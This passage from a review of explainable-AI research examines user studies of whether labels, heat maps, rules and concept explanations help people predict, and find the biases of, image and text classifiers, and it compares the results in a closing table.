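| Group with explanations (66 people) | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |

The control group did no better than chance overall, but they tended to err by expecting the network to be right, much like the second imaginary participant.

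The 32.5% may even overstate participants' insight into the network. Yang and colleagues didn't ask participants what they saw in a photograph, and used the true class instead. A participant who mistook a silky terrier for a Yorkshire terrier, as the network had, would have predicted the network's error simply by making the same mistake.

Familiarity with the classes provides better evidence for belief projection. Seven other people rated whether they could tell each pair of classes apart. Across all 631 participants, predictions for more familiar pairs were better when the network was right and worse when it was wrong. Knowing the classes well helps a user predict a classifier's output only when that output matches the user's own answer.

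The explanations were heat maps and four example photographs, two from each class. Yang and colleagues chose the examples by Bayesian teaching, which uses a model of the learner to find examples that should lead them to the network's answer. Heat maps made people better at predicting the network's errors and somewhat worse at predicting its correct outputs. Examples made no reliable difference on average, but well-chosen ones worked better than random ones when the network was right.

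Yang and colleagues suggest that people learn from examples what unfamiliar classes look like, and can tell from heat maps when the network is focusing on something odd. In the barn photograph, the heat map gave more weight to the weathervane than to the building. A person has to know what barns and flagpoles look like to find this suspicious, which may be why heat maps helped most with familiar classes.

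The gain was modest. Even with explanations, people predicted the network's errors less often than a coin toss would have. The overall gain also depends on the unusually high number of errors in the experiment. If both groups kept the same rates with a network that was right 90% of the time, the control group would predict 80% of its outputs and the group with explanations 75%. The explanations would stop helping overall once the network was right more than about 64% of the time. Belief projection is a reasonable way to predict an accurate classifier, but it fails on the errors, which are often what a user most needs to foresee.

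Yang and colleagues also varied the class names, showing some participants real names such as "Border terrier" and "Norwich terrier" and others "Category A" and "Category B". Real names helped slightly. An effect of the size they measured would raise a participant's accuracy from 80% to about 84% when the network was right, and from 40% to about 42% when it was wrong.

However, these were names of classes, not output labels. Nobody in the experiment saw a word such as "weathervane" that named a feature of the photograph, so the result doesn't show whether such words help. It also isn't good evidence that words matter little, because everyone who saw "Category A" also saw example photographs of that category.

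### Words that point to an unexpected class

Users can also go wrong when they know exactly which feature a classifier relied on. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained logistic regressions to tell one-star from five-star Amazon reviews. Such a classifier gives every word a weight, so there is no doubt that it uses the words. But some of the weights look backwards:

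- "Problems" is a sign of a positive review, because people write "no more problems" or "without any problems".
- "Fit" is a sign of a negative review of a car product. Buyers expect a part to fit and tend to mention it only when it doesn't.
- "Minutes" is positive for car products, which people install in minutes, and negative for pet products, which break within minutes.

These are real regularities in how people write, and the classifiers were accurate on reviews outside the training data. The label "problems" beside the class "positive" would be faithful, and any user would know the word and could find it in the review. But the user would fail at the third step by linking the word to the wrong class.

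To find such words, Qu and colleagues used a language model called BART to estimate how likely each word was to convey a positive opinion. They kept words for which BART's estimate was unclear or contradicted the classifier, but only if the classifier did measurably worse without the word. BART was a good stand-in for human intuition, since its estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with people's judgments of 600 other words.

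Then 300 participants judged four of the selected words each. Without help, they chose the right class for 50% of the words. For only 25% of the words, they chose the right class and also agreed that an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence. Random answers would give the same figures. This is partly because of how Qu and colleagues chose the words, and people would surely do better with "great" or "terrible".

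Other participants had tools to help them. A pie chart showed how many of the training reviews with the word were positive and how many were negative. Another tool listed 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word, and a third showed common phrases, such as "5 minutes to install". The table shows where each tool brought a statistically significant improvement over no help. In the last column, a valid use is a realistic example of how a reviewer might use the word to express the chosen opinion.

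| Tool | Right class | Right class, and accepted the word as evidence | Valid uses of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Users can almost tell the answer from the pie chart, because a word that occurs mostly in positive reviews will usually have a positive weight. People who had only the chart could identify the class without knowing the reason for it, and they didn't rate the system as more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people with no tool did. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead users to accept superficially that a model is right.

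The phrases supplied a reason, and showing them with the chart improved all three measures. Some of the improvement in valid uses may reflect copying, since the tool displayed ready-made examples. None of the tools made participants more confident in their answers.

The participants did not know at first how reviewers use these words. Some worked it out, and one wrote that "people don't tend to be happy if something just works". But a user who sees only a list of labels has no access to the training data and may not realize they need an explanation.

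### Rules with and without meaningful names

Users who can see a classifier's whole rule don't have to guess what the classifier uses. Inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning, produces readable rules made of predicates, which are names for properties or relations, such as "father". Experiments with these rules show how much users depend on the names when the rest of the rule is visible.

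Schmid, Zeller and colleagues (2017), in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, define the comprehensibility of a program as the average accuracy with which people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly. They tested this with 78 cognitive-science students who had taken a course in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The students saw a family tree and the rules for a relation called p. In one problem, p meant "grandparent":

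p(X, Y) if father(X, Z) and father(Z, Y)

p(X, Y) if father(X, Z) and mother(Z, Y)

p(X, Y) if mother(X, Z) and mother(Z, Y)

p(X, Y) if mother(X, Z) and father(Z, Y)

Half of the experiment's conditions replaced "father" and "mother" with q1 and q2, and the people's names with meaningless strings of letters. The logic stayed the same, but students could no longer draw on what they knew about families.

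Schmid and colleagues also tested whether an extra predicate would help. If p1(X, Y) means that X is the father or mother of Y, one line can replace all four:

p(X, Y) if p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y)

A learning program that introduces such a predicate has "invented" it. The program can't give the predicate a meaningful name, so the user has to recognize that p1 means "parent".

Students answered seven questions about each of four relations, such as whether p holds between two people. Average scores were higher with meaningful names for all four relations, but the difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather". The invented predicate helped with some problems and not with others. It was most clearly useful for "great-grandparent", which takes eight rules without it and three with it. Even there, the benefit was only marginally significant, and it appeared only when the other names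 were meaningless and the students answered the questions before trying to name p.

Students also had to say what p meant. Those who named it correctly got more of the seven questions right:

| Relation | Average score with a correct name | Average score with a wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 | 3.08 |

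Finding the right name may help people answer, or people who can already use the rules may find the name more easily. The experiment gives some support to the second explanation, because asking students to name the relation before they answered the questions didn't generally raise their scores.

The user's skill also matters. In a pilot study of 16 computer-science students with a strong background in logic, 13 answered every question correctly, whichever names they saw. Some had written meaningful names on their question sheets without being asked. Experts can apparently supply missing names when they have the complete rules. A list of labels doesn't include the rules, so a user who doesn't understand the names has no other information to interpret them.

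In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested whether learned rules can teach people something they can't work out from examples. They disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in an imaginary chemistry and asked 22 students to work out from test results when a reaction was exothermic. Only one student found the correct rules. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After seeing the rules that a program called Metagol had learned from the same results, they averaged 5.24.

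Practice could explain part of this improvement, but a separate group of 21 students who saw the rules without first trying to find them averaged 4.33, also far above 1.76. The low starting score of 1.76 may reflect caution as well as ignorance. Five of the seven questions offered a choice of true, false or "don't know", and a student who always guessed true or false would average 2.5 points on those five alone, so many students must have chosen "don't know".

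Muggleton and colleagues present the result as the first demonstration of Michie's ultra-strong criterion. It also shows that people can correctly apply a rule in a domain they know nothing about. But the students had studied Prolog, and the rules set out every step from the facts to the class, which output labels don't.

#### Correct explanations that do harm

Correct rules can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns occupying cells on islands, and win by holding three cells on one island or three with the same resource. A program learned a winning strategy, and participants saw explanations of it in words and pictures.

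How hard a strategy is to follow depends on the concepts used to state it. An earlier program's rule for winning in two moves amounts to choosing a move after which the opponent can't win at once and can't stop the player from winning on the next turn. To use this rule, the player must imagine every reply and every answer to it. Ai and colleagues gave their program the concept of a pair, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. With this concept, the rule is to choose a move that gives the player two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, which the player can check by looking at the board.

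Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window", which limits both how complex the rules are and how much a person must keep in mind to apply them. In their experiments, people who received explanations within the window did significantly better than people who learned alone, while those who received explanations outside it did significantly worse. The harmful explanations were true but too demanding for people to apply in their heads.

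Later work studied how to present such rules. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) reports that people understand more when they learn simple concepts before complex ones. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who learned alone with people who read explanations written by language models or by experts. It concludes that the language models' explanations are not yet good enough to teach people an active learning strategy, in which the learner chooses what to find out next.

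These experiments measured how well people apply a rule or play a game, not how well they use labels to predict an opaque classifier's behavior. They provide indirect evidence that familiar names are useful, but that people also need a manageable way to get from the names to an answer.

### Supplying the missing knowledge by machine

If users lack the knowledge to connect labels to a class, a machine could supply it. Doran and colleagues propose a reasoning engine that would look up a comprehensible system's labels in a knowledge base, a store of facts about how concepts relate, and deduce how the labels relate to the class. For the brewery, the knowledge base might contain the facts that a mash tun is a vessel for soaking malt and that breweries soak malt to make beer. The engine could combine these into an argument for "brewery".

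This would help users understand unfamiliar words and how objects relate to classes. It would also address Doran and colleagues' worry that two analysts might explain the same decision differently, since everyone would receive the same argument. The argument would instead vary with the choice of knowledge base, because an engine without facts about distilleries would produce a more confident argument than one with them.

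The engine would not, however, discover whether the classifier used the link. Its explanation depends on three things:

explanation = E(labels, class, knowledge base)

Of the earlier classifiers, A relies on machinery and B relies on the watermark, but both would give the engine the same inputs for a watermarked factory photograph. The engine would therefore produce the same explanations for both, and no improvement to the knowledge base could change that.

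The review classifiers pose a different difficulty, because the classifier treats the word "problems" as a sign of a positive review. General knowledge suggests the opposite, so an engine with a dictionary could not easily justify the label "positive". Qu and colleagues' participants benefited from phrases taken from the training reviews, which gave them knowledge about the data rather than about the world in general.

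Doran and colleagues mention a possible remedy: extracting symbolic rules from the neural network and reasoning with them. The engine would then use information about the classifier itself. Its explanation could be faithful if the extracted rules were, so the difficulty would shift to extracting faithful rules.

#### Concept induction

Concept induction also draws on a knowledge base, but it starts from groups of examples. Sarker and Hitzler (2018), in *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics*, describe the task as finding a description that fits a set of positive examples but not a set of negative ones. With P for the positive examples, N for the negative examples and K for the knowledge base, the search is for a description D such that:

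K implies D(a) for every a in P

K does not imply D(b) for any b in N

In a constructed example, the positive examples are photographs that a classifier labeled "factory", and the negative examples are photographs it labeled something else.

| Photograph | Classifier's output | Objects in the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factory | Conveyor belt, worker |
| 2 | Factory | Lathe, worker |
| 3 | Factory | Hydraulic press |
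| 4 | Other | Sofa, lamp |
| 5 | Other | Desk, worker |

"Contains a worker" doesn't work, because it misses photograph 3 and includes photograph 5. "Contains a conveyor belt" fits only photograph 1. But if the knowledge base lists conveyor belts, lathes and hydraulic presses as kinds of industrial equipment, "contains industrial equipment" fits the first three photographs and neither of the others. Nobody had marked industrial equipment in any photograph. The concept came from the knowledge base, and a user who has never heard of a lathe can understand it.

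Exact searches are slow because they repeatedly run a program that works out what the knowledge base implies. Sarker and Hitzler's algorithm runs this program far less often and can be faster by several orders of magnitude, but it searches less thoroughly. They report that in many cases its descriptions still handle a reasonably high share of the examples correctly.

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) applies concept induction to neurons in an image network. Its knowledge base is a hierarchy of about 2 million classes drawn from Wikipedia, and its images come from ADE20k. The method searches for a description that separates one group of images from another, and the paper treats that description as a hypothesis about what the neuron responds to. Unlike Network Dissection, concept induction can use the hierarchy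 to choose a concept more general than any that people marked in the images.

Concept induction has an advantage over the reasoning engine because its examples can come from the classifier's own behavior. For classifier B, the positive examples would be the 95 factory photographs with a watermark, and the negative examples would include the five without one. A strict search would reject "contains industrial equipment" because it also fits those five. If someone had marked the watermarks, the search could find the true rule. Otherwise, a strict search might find nothing, and the user could at least infer that something was missing. A search that tolerates a few exceptions would probably accept "contains industrial equipment", leaving the user with a sensible but false account of B.

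Studies with people have mostly examined whether the descriptions make sense to them. According to the 2023 paper on neurons, an earlier study by Widmer and colleagues showed that concept induction can produce labels that are meaningful to people inspecting data. That study's title describes the task as "explaining data differentials", or differences between sets of data. A description can capture such a difference well without being the reason for any classifier's decision. *Concept Induction using LLMs* (2024) also presents a user experiment, which assesses concept induction with large language models.

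Judgments like these can show that a description is comprehensible or plausible, but researchers still have to change the photographs to find out whether the classifier's decision depends on what the description mentions.

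## Experiments on whether labels help users predict and diagnose a classifier

A faithful label may still not help a user work with the classifier, even if the user knows exactly what the label means. Researchers have to test whether it helps by setting people a task and comparing those who see the labels with those who don't. Published experiments often leave out the group without labels, test explanations that aren't words, or set a task that people can do without knowing anything about the classifier.

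### What each task can show

The usual tasks differ in how far a participant can get on general knowledge alone.

| Task | What the participant does | What can produce a good score without any understanding of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the class | Reads the labels and names the class | Knowing which objects go with which class |
| Predict the output | Sees a new photograph and says what the classifier will output, right or wrong | Recognizing what the photograph shows, if the classifier is usually right |
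| Spot errors | Sees a photograph and the output and says whether the output is wrong | Recognizing what the photograph shows |
| Find the attribute | Says which properties of the input affect the output | Guessing, or naming what would matter to a person |

Users would seem to understand classifier B from the earlier example, which recognizes factories by a watermark, if they were tested only on the first three tasks. On the original 100 factory photographs, users could guess the class from the object labels and predict all but five of B's outputs. They would also spot those five errors easily, because the photographs plainly show factories. But if someone asked what B relies on, they would wrongly answer "machinery".

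Finding the attribute the classifier relies on is therefore the most revealing task, but researchers can score the answers only if they already know what that attribute is. They can learn this by training a classifier on data with a built-in bias and then measuring how its output responds to each attribute.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, chose this task after considering several others. Some earlier studies of concept-based explanations had only asked people to match images to a concept, which tests whether people can read the explanation but not what they learn about the model. Another option was to ask whether a model was fit for use, but in pilot studies people called a model fit even when they knew it was biased.

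### Guessing the class from a list of objects

*A Dynamic Data Driven Approach for Explainable Scene Understanding* (2022) has the weakest task. Its classifier uses a ResNet-18, a relatively small image network, to detect 30 groups of objects, and from these it computes which of 14 types of indoor scene an image shows, such as "bathroom" or "theater". One group consists of a mirror, a sink, soap, a soap bar, a towel and a towel rack.

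For each of 50 scenes, 15 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a list of the groups whose influence (probability times weight) was above 1. They then chose from four classes, the true one and three others picked at random. The most common answer was correct for 49 of the 50 scenes (98%).

The classifier was right about all 50 scenes, so participants could succeed by choosing the place where they would expect to find the listed objects. Someone who reads "sink, soap, towel" can pick a bathroom over a church, a theater or a workshop without knowing anything about the classifier. The paper concludes only that the explanations are plausible, which the result supports.

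Counting only the most common answer also hides individual mistakes. If each of the 15 people were right 60% of the time, and their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, the most common answer would still be right for about 97% of scenes.

The test would have been more informative if it had included scenes that the classifier got wrong. When the classifier combined all eight views of a scene, it classified 85 of its 140 test scenes correctly (60.7%). A person who always named the true class would therefore predict its output correctly for only those 85. For the other 55, the list of groups might have helped. If the classifier mistook a kitchen for a dining room because it detected plates, cups and forks, a reader of the list might correctly predict "dining room". The classifier uses these labels to choose the class, so they could contain clues to its errors,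 but the experiment didn't test this.

The same paper also asked 20 people whether the groups of objects made sense. By the most common answer, 74.1% of the groups were meaningful, 11.1% were possibly meaningful, and 14.8% were meaningless. The method had often added one or two stray objects to a sensible group or merged two sensible groups. The answers show that people can make sense of most of the labels, but the question wasn't about any particular decision.

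A more recent study also used a task that doesn't test understanding of the classifier. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures a classifier responds to strongly. A language model then uses descriptions of these pictures to write a report on what the classifier seems to rely on, including possible biases. Like output labels, the report puts the classifier's features into words, but it covers a whole class instead of one photograph.

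However, the user study tested DEXTER's pictures, not its reports. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 100 participants compared pictures from DEXTER and an earlier method, DiffExplainer, with heat maps from SalientImageNet, a collection of ImageNet photographs annotated with the features that a network responds to. Participants could say that a picture resembled the highlighted features in appearance, in meaning or context, or not at all ("none"). They favored DEXTER for meaning and context and DiffExplainer for appearance, and they answered "none" less often for DEXTER. Carnemolla and colleagues take this last result as a sign that DEXTER's pictures agree better with the regions that matter to the classifier. The study is a reasonable check on the pictures, but participants never had to say what the classifier would do or why.

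### Predicting the output with 8, 16 or 32 concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues set a harder task in 2022. They explained the outputs of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize 365 types of scene, using weighted formulas like the one for "golf course". To keep the task manageable, they offered participants only four classes at a time. Each photograph involved three steps:

1. The participant looked at the photograph and a list of concepts and marked each concept as present or absent.
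2. The interface put these answers into the formulas for the four classes and displayed a score for each class.
3. The participant chose the class that they thought the network had output.

Three groups had 8, 16, or 32 concepts to check. A fourth group had no concepts and instead saw ten example photographs that the network had assigned to a class. All 125 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and on average they rated their experience with machine learning at 2.5 out of 5. The group with 32 concepts had 50 participants, who judged five photographs instead of ten because the full set had proved too long and overwhelming. The other groups had 25 participants each.

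| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Share of the concepts present that participants recognized | Accuracy in predicting the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | Not applicable | 60.0% |

Participants with longer lists overlooked more of the concepts. They also spent less time on each one, about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32. Haste may partly explain why they overlooked more, but the longer lists may also have contained objects that were harder to see.

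For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues based accuracy on the class that scored highest given the concepts each participant had marked, not on the class the participant chose in the third step. A participant could therefore do well by recognizing objects, without looking at the formulas or thinking about the network. Participants in the group with example photographs had to make the prediction themselves, so the study compares the output of a formula that used people's answers with people's own judgment.

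Ramaswamy and colleagues also used only photographs for which the explanation agreed with the network, so the network's actual output would always get the highest score if a participant marked every concept correctly. All the wrong predictions in the concept groups must therefore have come from mistakes in marking concepts. In the earlier example, the photograph of a street scored 3.78 for "golf course" and 5.83 for "street". A participant who overlooked the building would raise the score for "golf course" to 5.72, and might also change the score for "street". A few such mistakes can easily change the prediction.

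In ordinary use, nobody would have removed the photographs for which the formula disagrees with the network. If the formula matched the network's output 80% of the time, a user who followed it would predict the output correctly only 80% of the time, even if they recognized every object.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offer "little to no advantage" over examples, and their results are consistent with this. Accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher with 8 concepts than with examples, but accuracy varied greatly between participants. With 25 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about ±15 points, so the experiment cannot rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

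The experiment can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none, because every group received one. All the groups did far better than the 25% expected from random guessing among four classes. But people who saw only the photograph and the four class names might also have done well. Yang and colleagues' control group did well without explanations when the network was right, although it had only two options to choose from.

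In the second part of the study, participants chose between explanations with different numbers of concepts. Bar charts showed how often each kind of explanation matched the network, so they could weigh simplicity against correctness.

| Number of concepts | Share of participants who preferred it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 12% |
| 8 | 28% |
| 16 | 33% |
| 32 | 21% |
| 64 | 6% |

One participant wrote "the lesser, the better", while another preferred 32 concepts as the most correct option. Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper limit of 32 concepts from the study and consider explanations much less useful beyond it. Their evidence for this limit is mostly participants' preferences, since no group tried to predict outputs with more than 32 concepts. Accuracy was almost the same with 32 concepts as with 8, but the longer lists took people much more time. This is a good reason to keep explanations short,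 but it doesn't show that the limit should be 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues also note that developers looking for faults might accept more complexity than these participants did.

Participants in this experiment had to find the objects themselves, whereas the system in the factory example lists them. Printed labels would spare users this step, which is where the participants made their mistakes. If a detector found every object in these photographs, the formulas would always predict the network's output, because of how Ramaswamy and colleagues selected the photographs, but a real detector would make mistakes. Comparing people who mark the concepts themselves with people who receive a detector's list would show how much the list helps.

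### Predicting the output from image regions

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, tested predictions with 465 participants. Their explanations mark regions of a photograph and don't name them. VisionLogic produces them as follows:

1. It ranks the features in the classifier's last layer by how much each contributes to the predicted class.
2. It adds the contributions in order until they are enough to reproduce the classifier's output, and keeps only those features.
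3. It sets a threshold for each feature, above or below which the feature counts as active.
4. It blurs candidate regions of the photograph and accepts the first region whose removal makes the feature inactive.

The fourth step ties each region to the classifier's internal computation. If blurring a dog's ears leaves a feature active, VisionLogic doesn't present the ears alone as the evidence for that feature. But the test doesn't check whether blurring a region changes the predicted class.

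For a typical photograph, VisionLogic needs only one feature to reproduce the output of a ResNet-50 and three for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a newer type of network). Both are far fewer than the 32 concepts in the longest list that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested. A short list can still be hard to understand, because one feature may respond to different things in different classes.

In a study by Geng and colleagues, participants looked at photographs together with a classifier's outputs and explanations, and tried to work out the rule behind the outputs. They then predicted the outputs for new photographs. The study used three pairs of similar animals: huskies and wolves, otters and beavers, and kit foxes and red foxes. This task is better than guessing the class from labels, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new cases.

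Participants using VisionLogic did better on all three pairs than participants using ACE or CRAFT, two established methods. The differences were statistically significant for the first two pairs but not for the third, the foxes. ACE groups similar pieces of images into concepts and then scores the concepts with TCAV.

The study also had a reference group, called "Baseline". A group's utility score is its average accuracy over three sessions divided by the Baseline group's average, so a score above 1 means the group did better than Baseline.

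| Animals | Baseline accuracy in sessions 1, 2 and 3 | ACE accuracy in sessions 1, 2 and 3 | ACE utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 65.7%, 68.6%, 70.3% | 60.4%, 71.1%, 74.6% | 1.01 |
| Otter or beaver | 84.4%, 90.3%, 92.2% | 80.4%, 85.7%, 90.5% | 0.96 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 84.1%, 89.0%, 84.1% | 80.6%, 83.2%, 76.2% | 0.93 |

ACE was therefore a weak comparison. It scored barely higher than Baseline on the first pair and lower on the other two, so a method can significantly outperform ACE without helping people much. On the foxes, Geng and colleagues mark the Baseline score of 1.00 as the best result, so VisionLogic outscored the other two methods there but not Baseline.

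The averages also don't show learning over time. With huskies and wolves, people who used ACE started about 5 points below the Baseline group and finished about 4 points above it. People may need practice to use an explanation, so an experiment with a single short session could underestimate how much it helps.

Geng and colleagues attribute the better understanding to regions that their tests connect to the classifier's decision. This is plausible, but the three methods also differ in how they choose and display features. Researchers could isolate the effect of the tests by showing one group regions that pass the blurring test and another group regions that fail it, in the same visual style. The results also provide little evidence about whether words help, because people looked at highlighted parts of photographs and had to decide for themselves what those parts had in common.

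### Object or caption

For their 2017 paper on TCAV, Kim and colleagues asked people what a network relies on. They trained networks to recognize zebras, cabs and cucumbers in pictures with a caption written at the bottom. In one set of training pictures, the caption always matched the object, so a picture of a cab had the word "cab". In other sets, they replaced some captions with random words. A network could learn to use the object, the caption or both.

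Kim and colleagues tested each network on pictures without captions to find out whether it had learned to rely on the object or the caption. A network that relied on the object would remain accurate, while one that relied on the caption would do worse. All the networks relied more on the object for cabs, but for cucumbers they sometimes relied on the object and sometimes on the caption. The TCAV scores for "object" and "caption" closely followed these results.

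Kim and colleagues then asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge from heat maps how much a network had relied on the object in a picture and how much on the caption. Two methods produced the heat maps, for a network trained with entirely reliable captions or one trained with entirely random captions. In each task, participants saw four pictures with their heat maps, rated the importance of the object and the caption from 1 to 10, and said how confident they were. They identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one heat-map method led people to the right conclusion, the other didn't.

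Yeh and colleagues write in their 2022 survey that people who saw TCAV scores were "almost always able to predict the correct model source". But the 2017 paper reports no test in which participants saw TCAV scores. It compares the ratings people gave after seeing heat maps with scores that a computer calculated. Been Kim co-wrote both works, so the survey may draw on an unpublished experiment, but it cites the earlier paper and gives no further details. The survey also describes the 52% as a share of users, though it was a share of judgments.

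The published experiment is therefore good evidence that people couldn't tell from these heat maps what the networks relied on, but it isn't evidence that concept scores help people. Even the result in the survey would show little about people's understanding. Someone who reads that "object" has a score of 0.9 and "caption" 0.3 only has to pick the larger number, and will be right whenever the scores are right.

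### Finding a classifier's hidden biases

Sixt and colleagues compared explanations with a simpler method: showing people a set of inputs along with the classifier's outputs. They point out that people often discover biases this way. For example, Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping program favored white people over people of color.

Sixt and colleagues invented two animals called Peeky and Stretchy. Both consist of eight blocks and have one pair of legs that moves. Peeky's movable legs point inward and Stretchy's point outward, but in some pictures the legs are in between and the two are impossible to tell apart. The researchers also biased the animals' color and block shape. In the ambiguous cases, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. Peekies with clearly inward legs tended to have cubic blocks, while Stretchies with clearly outward legs tended to have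 round ones.

The classifier was an invertible neural network, which can turn its internal numbers back into a picture, with 96.7% accuracy. Because a program draws the animals, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and see how the output changed. They found that the classifier relied on leg position, color and shape, but not on background or posture.

Participants saw one of three explanations:

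- Grid: 50 pictures in five columns, from those the classifier was very certain were Peeky to those it was very certain were Stretchy.
- Counterfactuals: rows of pictures in which an animal gradually changes so that the classifier's output shifts from one class to the other.
- Concepts: rows of pictures with highlighted regions. An automatic method had found patterns in the network's activations, and the researchers showed the five patterns that went most closely with the output.

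The researchers first checked that the grid left room for improvement. Of 43 people who used it in a preliminary study, 86% recognized that leg position mattered, but only 49% recognized that color did. For the main study, the researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees through the website Prolific. Participants watched three tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. The researchers then removed 48 whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, leaving 192. Participants marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant, so random answers would be right half the time.

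| Attribute | Relevant to the classifier? | Correct with grid | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Color | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| **Average** | | **80.8%** | **84.5%** | **32.2%** |

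The overall difference between the grid and the counterfactuals could easily be due to chance. The concepts did far worse than either, and worse than random answers, so they misled people about the classifier. About 68% of the people who saw them said that color was irrelevant, and 81% said that the background was relevant.

Participants' written answers help explain why. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One wrote that if the legs mattered, the system should have highlighted only the legs and nearby blocks, but at least the whole animal was highlighted in every picture. Another pointed out that a highlighted animal could mean its color, shape or rotation was relevant. Highlighting can't separate these attributes because they occupy the same pixels.

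Sixt and colleagues had predicted this difficulty and deliberately made the attributes in the pictures overlap. This made the test difficult for explanations that highlight regions, but not unrealistic. In photographs of faces, for example, signs of race and gender also occupy the same pixels.

Words could avoid this problem, because "red" and "round" are different labels even when they describe the same block. But even correctly named patterns would have been a poor guide to what the classifier does here, because the highlighted patterns' correlations with its output were only 0.21 to 0.34. The experiment is strong evidence against these unnamed concepts, but only indirect evidence about output labels.

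The other two explanations also misled some people. Participants who used the grid often expected a relevant attribute to hold without exception. They saw both red and blue Peekies and concluded that color didn't matter, although it influenced the ambiguous cases. Among those who saw counterfactuals, 12 people called the background relevant because its color changed slightly along each row. Output labels could lead to both mistakes. Users may wrongly dismiss "conveyor belt" because it appears with two different classes, or give too much importance to an incidental label.

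The distinction between relevant and irrelevant attributes was less clear than the scoring implies. Changing the blocks' shape reversed the classifier's output in 3.9% of cases, and bending the animal reversed it in 3.6%. The researchers treated shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant because only shape's effect had a fairly consistent direction. A participant who called posture relevant was therefore not entirely wrong. But this can't explain the poor result for concepts, because the same scoring applied to all three groups and the concepts group did worst on every attribute.

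### Diagnosing errors

A user who wants to diagnose a classifier also has to find out why it makes mistakes. In 2017, Kim and colleagues tried to do this with named concepts by applying TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can damage sight, from photographs of the eye. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). The network often gave grade 2 to eyes that had grade 1.

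TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 also raised the network's score for grade 1. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less importance for grade 1. Because the concept had a name, she could use her medical knowledge to criticize the network, which she might not have been able to do with a heat map alone.

Her suggestion may not have identified the cause of the errors, though. If the aneurysms raise the score for grade 1, they should by themselves make the network more likely to output grade 1. They could make it output grade 2 too often only if they raised the grade 2 score even more. Kim and colleagues don't report testing whether changing the network reduced the errors. The case also involved only one expert and no comparison with a doctor who lacked the TCAV results, so it illustrates how labels could help someone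 diagnose a network's errors but doesn't show that this diagnosis was right.

A controlled experiment could show two groups the same photographs and outputs, give labels to only one group, and ask both groups which outputs are wrong. The researchers would have to report results for correct and incorrect outputs separately, because if a classifier is right 90% of the time, a participant who accepts every output scores 90% without finding any errors. Yang and colleagues separated the two kinds of output in their experiment on belief projection, but their explanations were heat maps and example photographs, not labels.

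### The experiments compared

| Study | Classifier | Participants and task | Explanation | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Dynamic Data Driven Approach for Explainable Scene Understanding*, 2022 | ResNet-18 with logistic regression, for indoor scenes | 15 people guessed the class | Names of influential groups of objects | None | The most common answer was right for 98% of 50 correctly classified scenes |
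| Carnemolla and colleagues, 2025 | Image network, with heat maps from SalientImageNet | 100 people judged how pictures resembled highlighted features | Generated pictures | Pictures from DiffExplainer | People favored DEXTER for meaning and DiffExplainer for appearance |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022 | ResNet-18, for 365 types of scene | 125 people marked concepts and predicted the output | Formulas with 8, 16 or 32 named concepts | Example photographs; no group without an explanation | 63.2% to 64.8% with concepts, 60.0% with examples |
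| Geng and colleagues, 2025 | Image classifiers, for three pairs of similar animals | 465 people predicted the output for new photographs | Image regions | Baseline, ACE and CRAFT, among others | VisionLogic beat ACE and CRAFT on all three pairs, significantly on two |
| Kim and colleagues, 2017 | Networks for zebras, cabs and cucumbers | 50 people judged whether the object or the caption mattered more | Heat maps | None that saw TCAV scores | Right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing |
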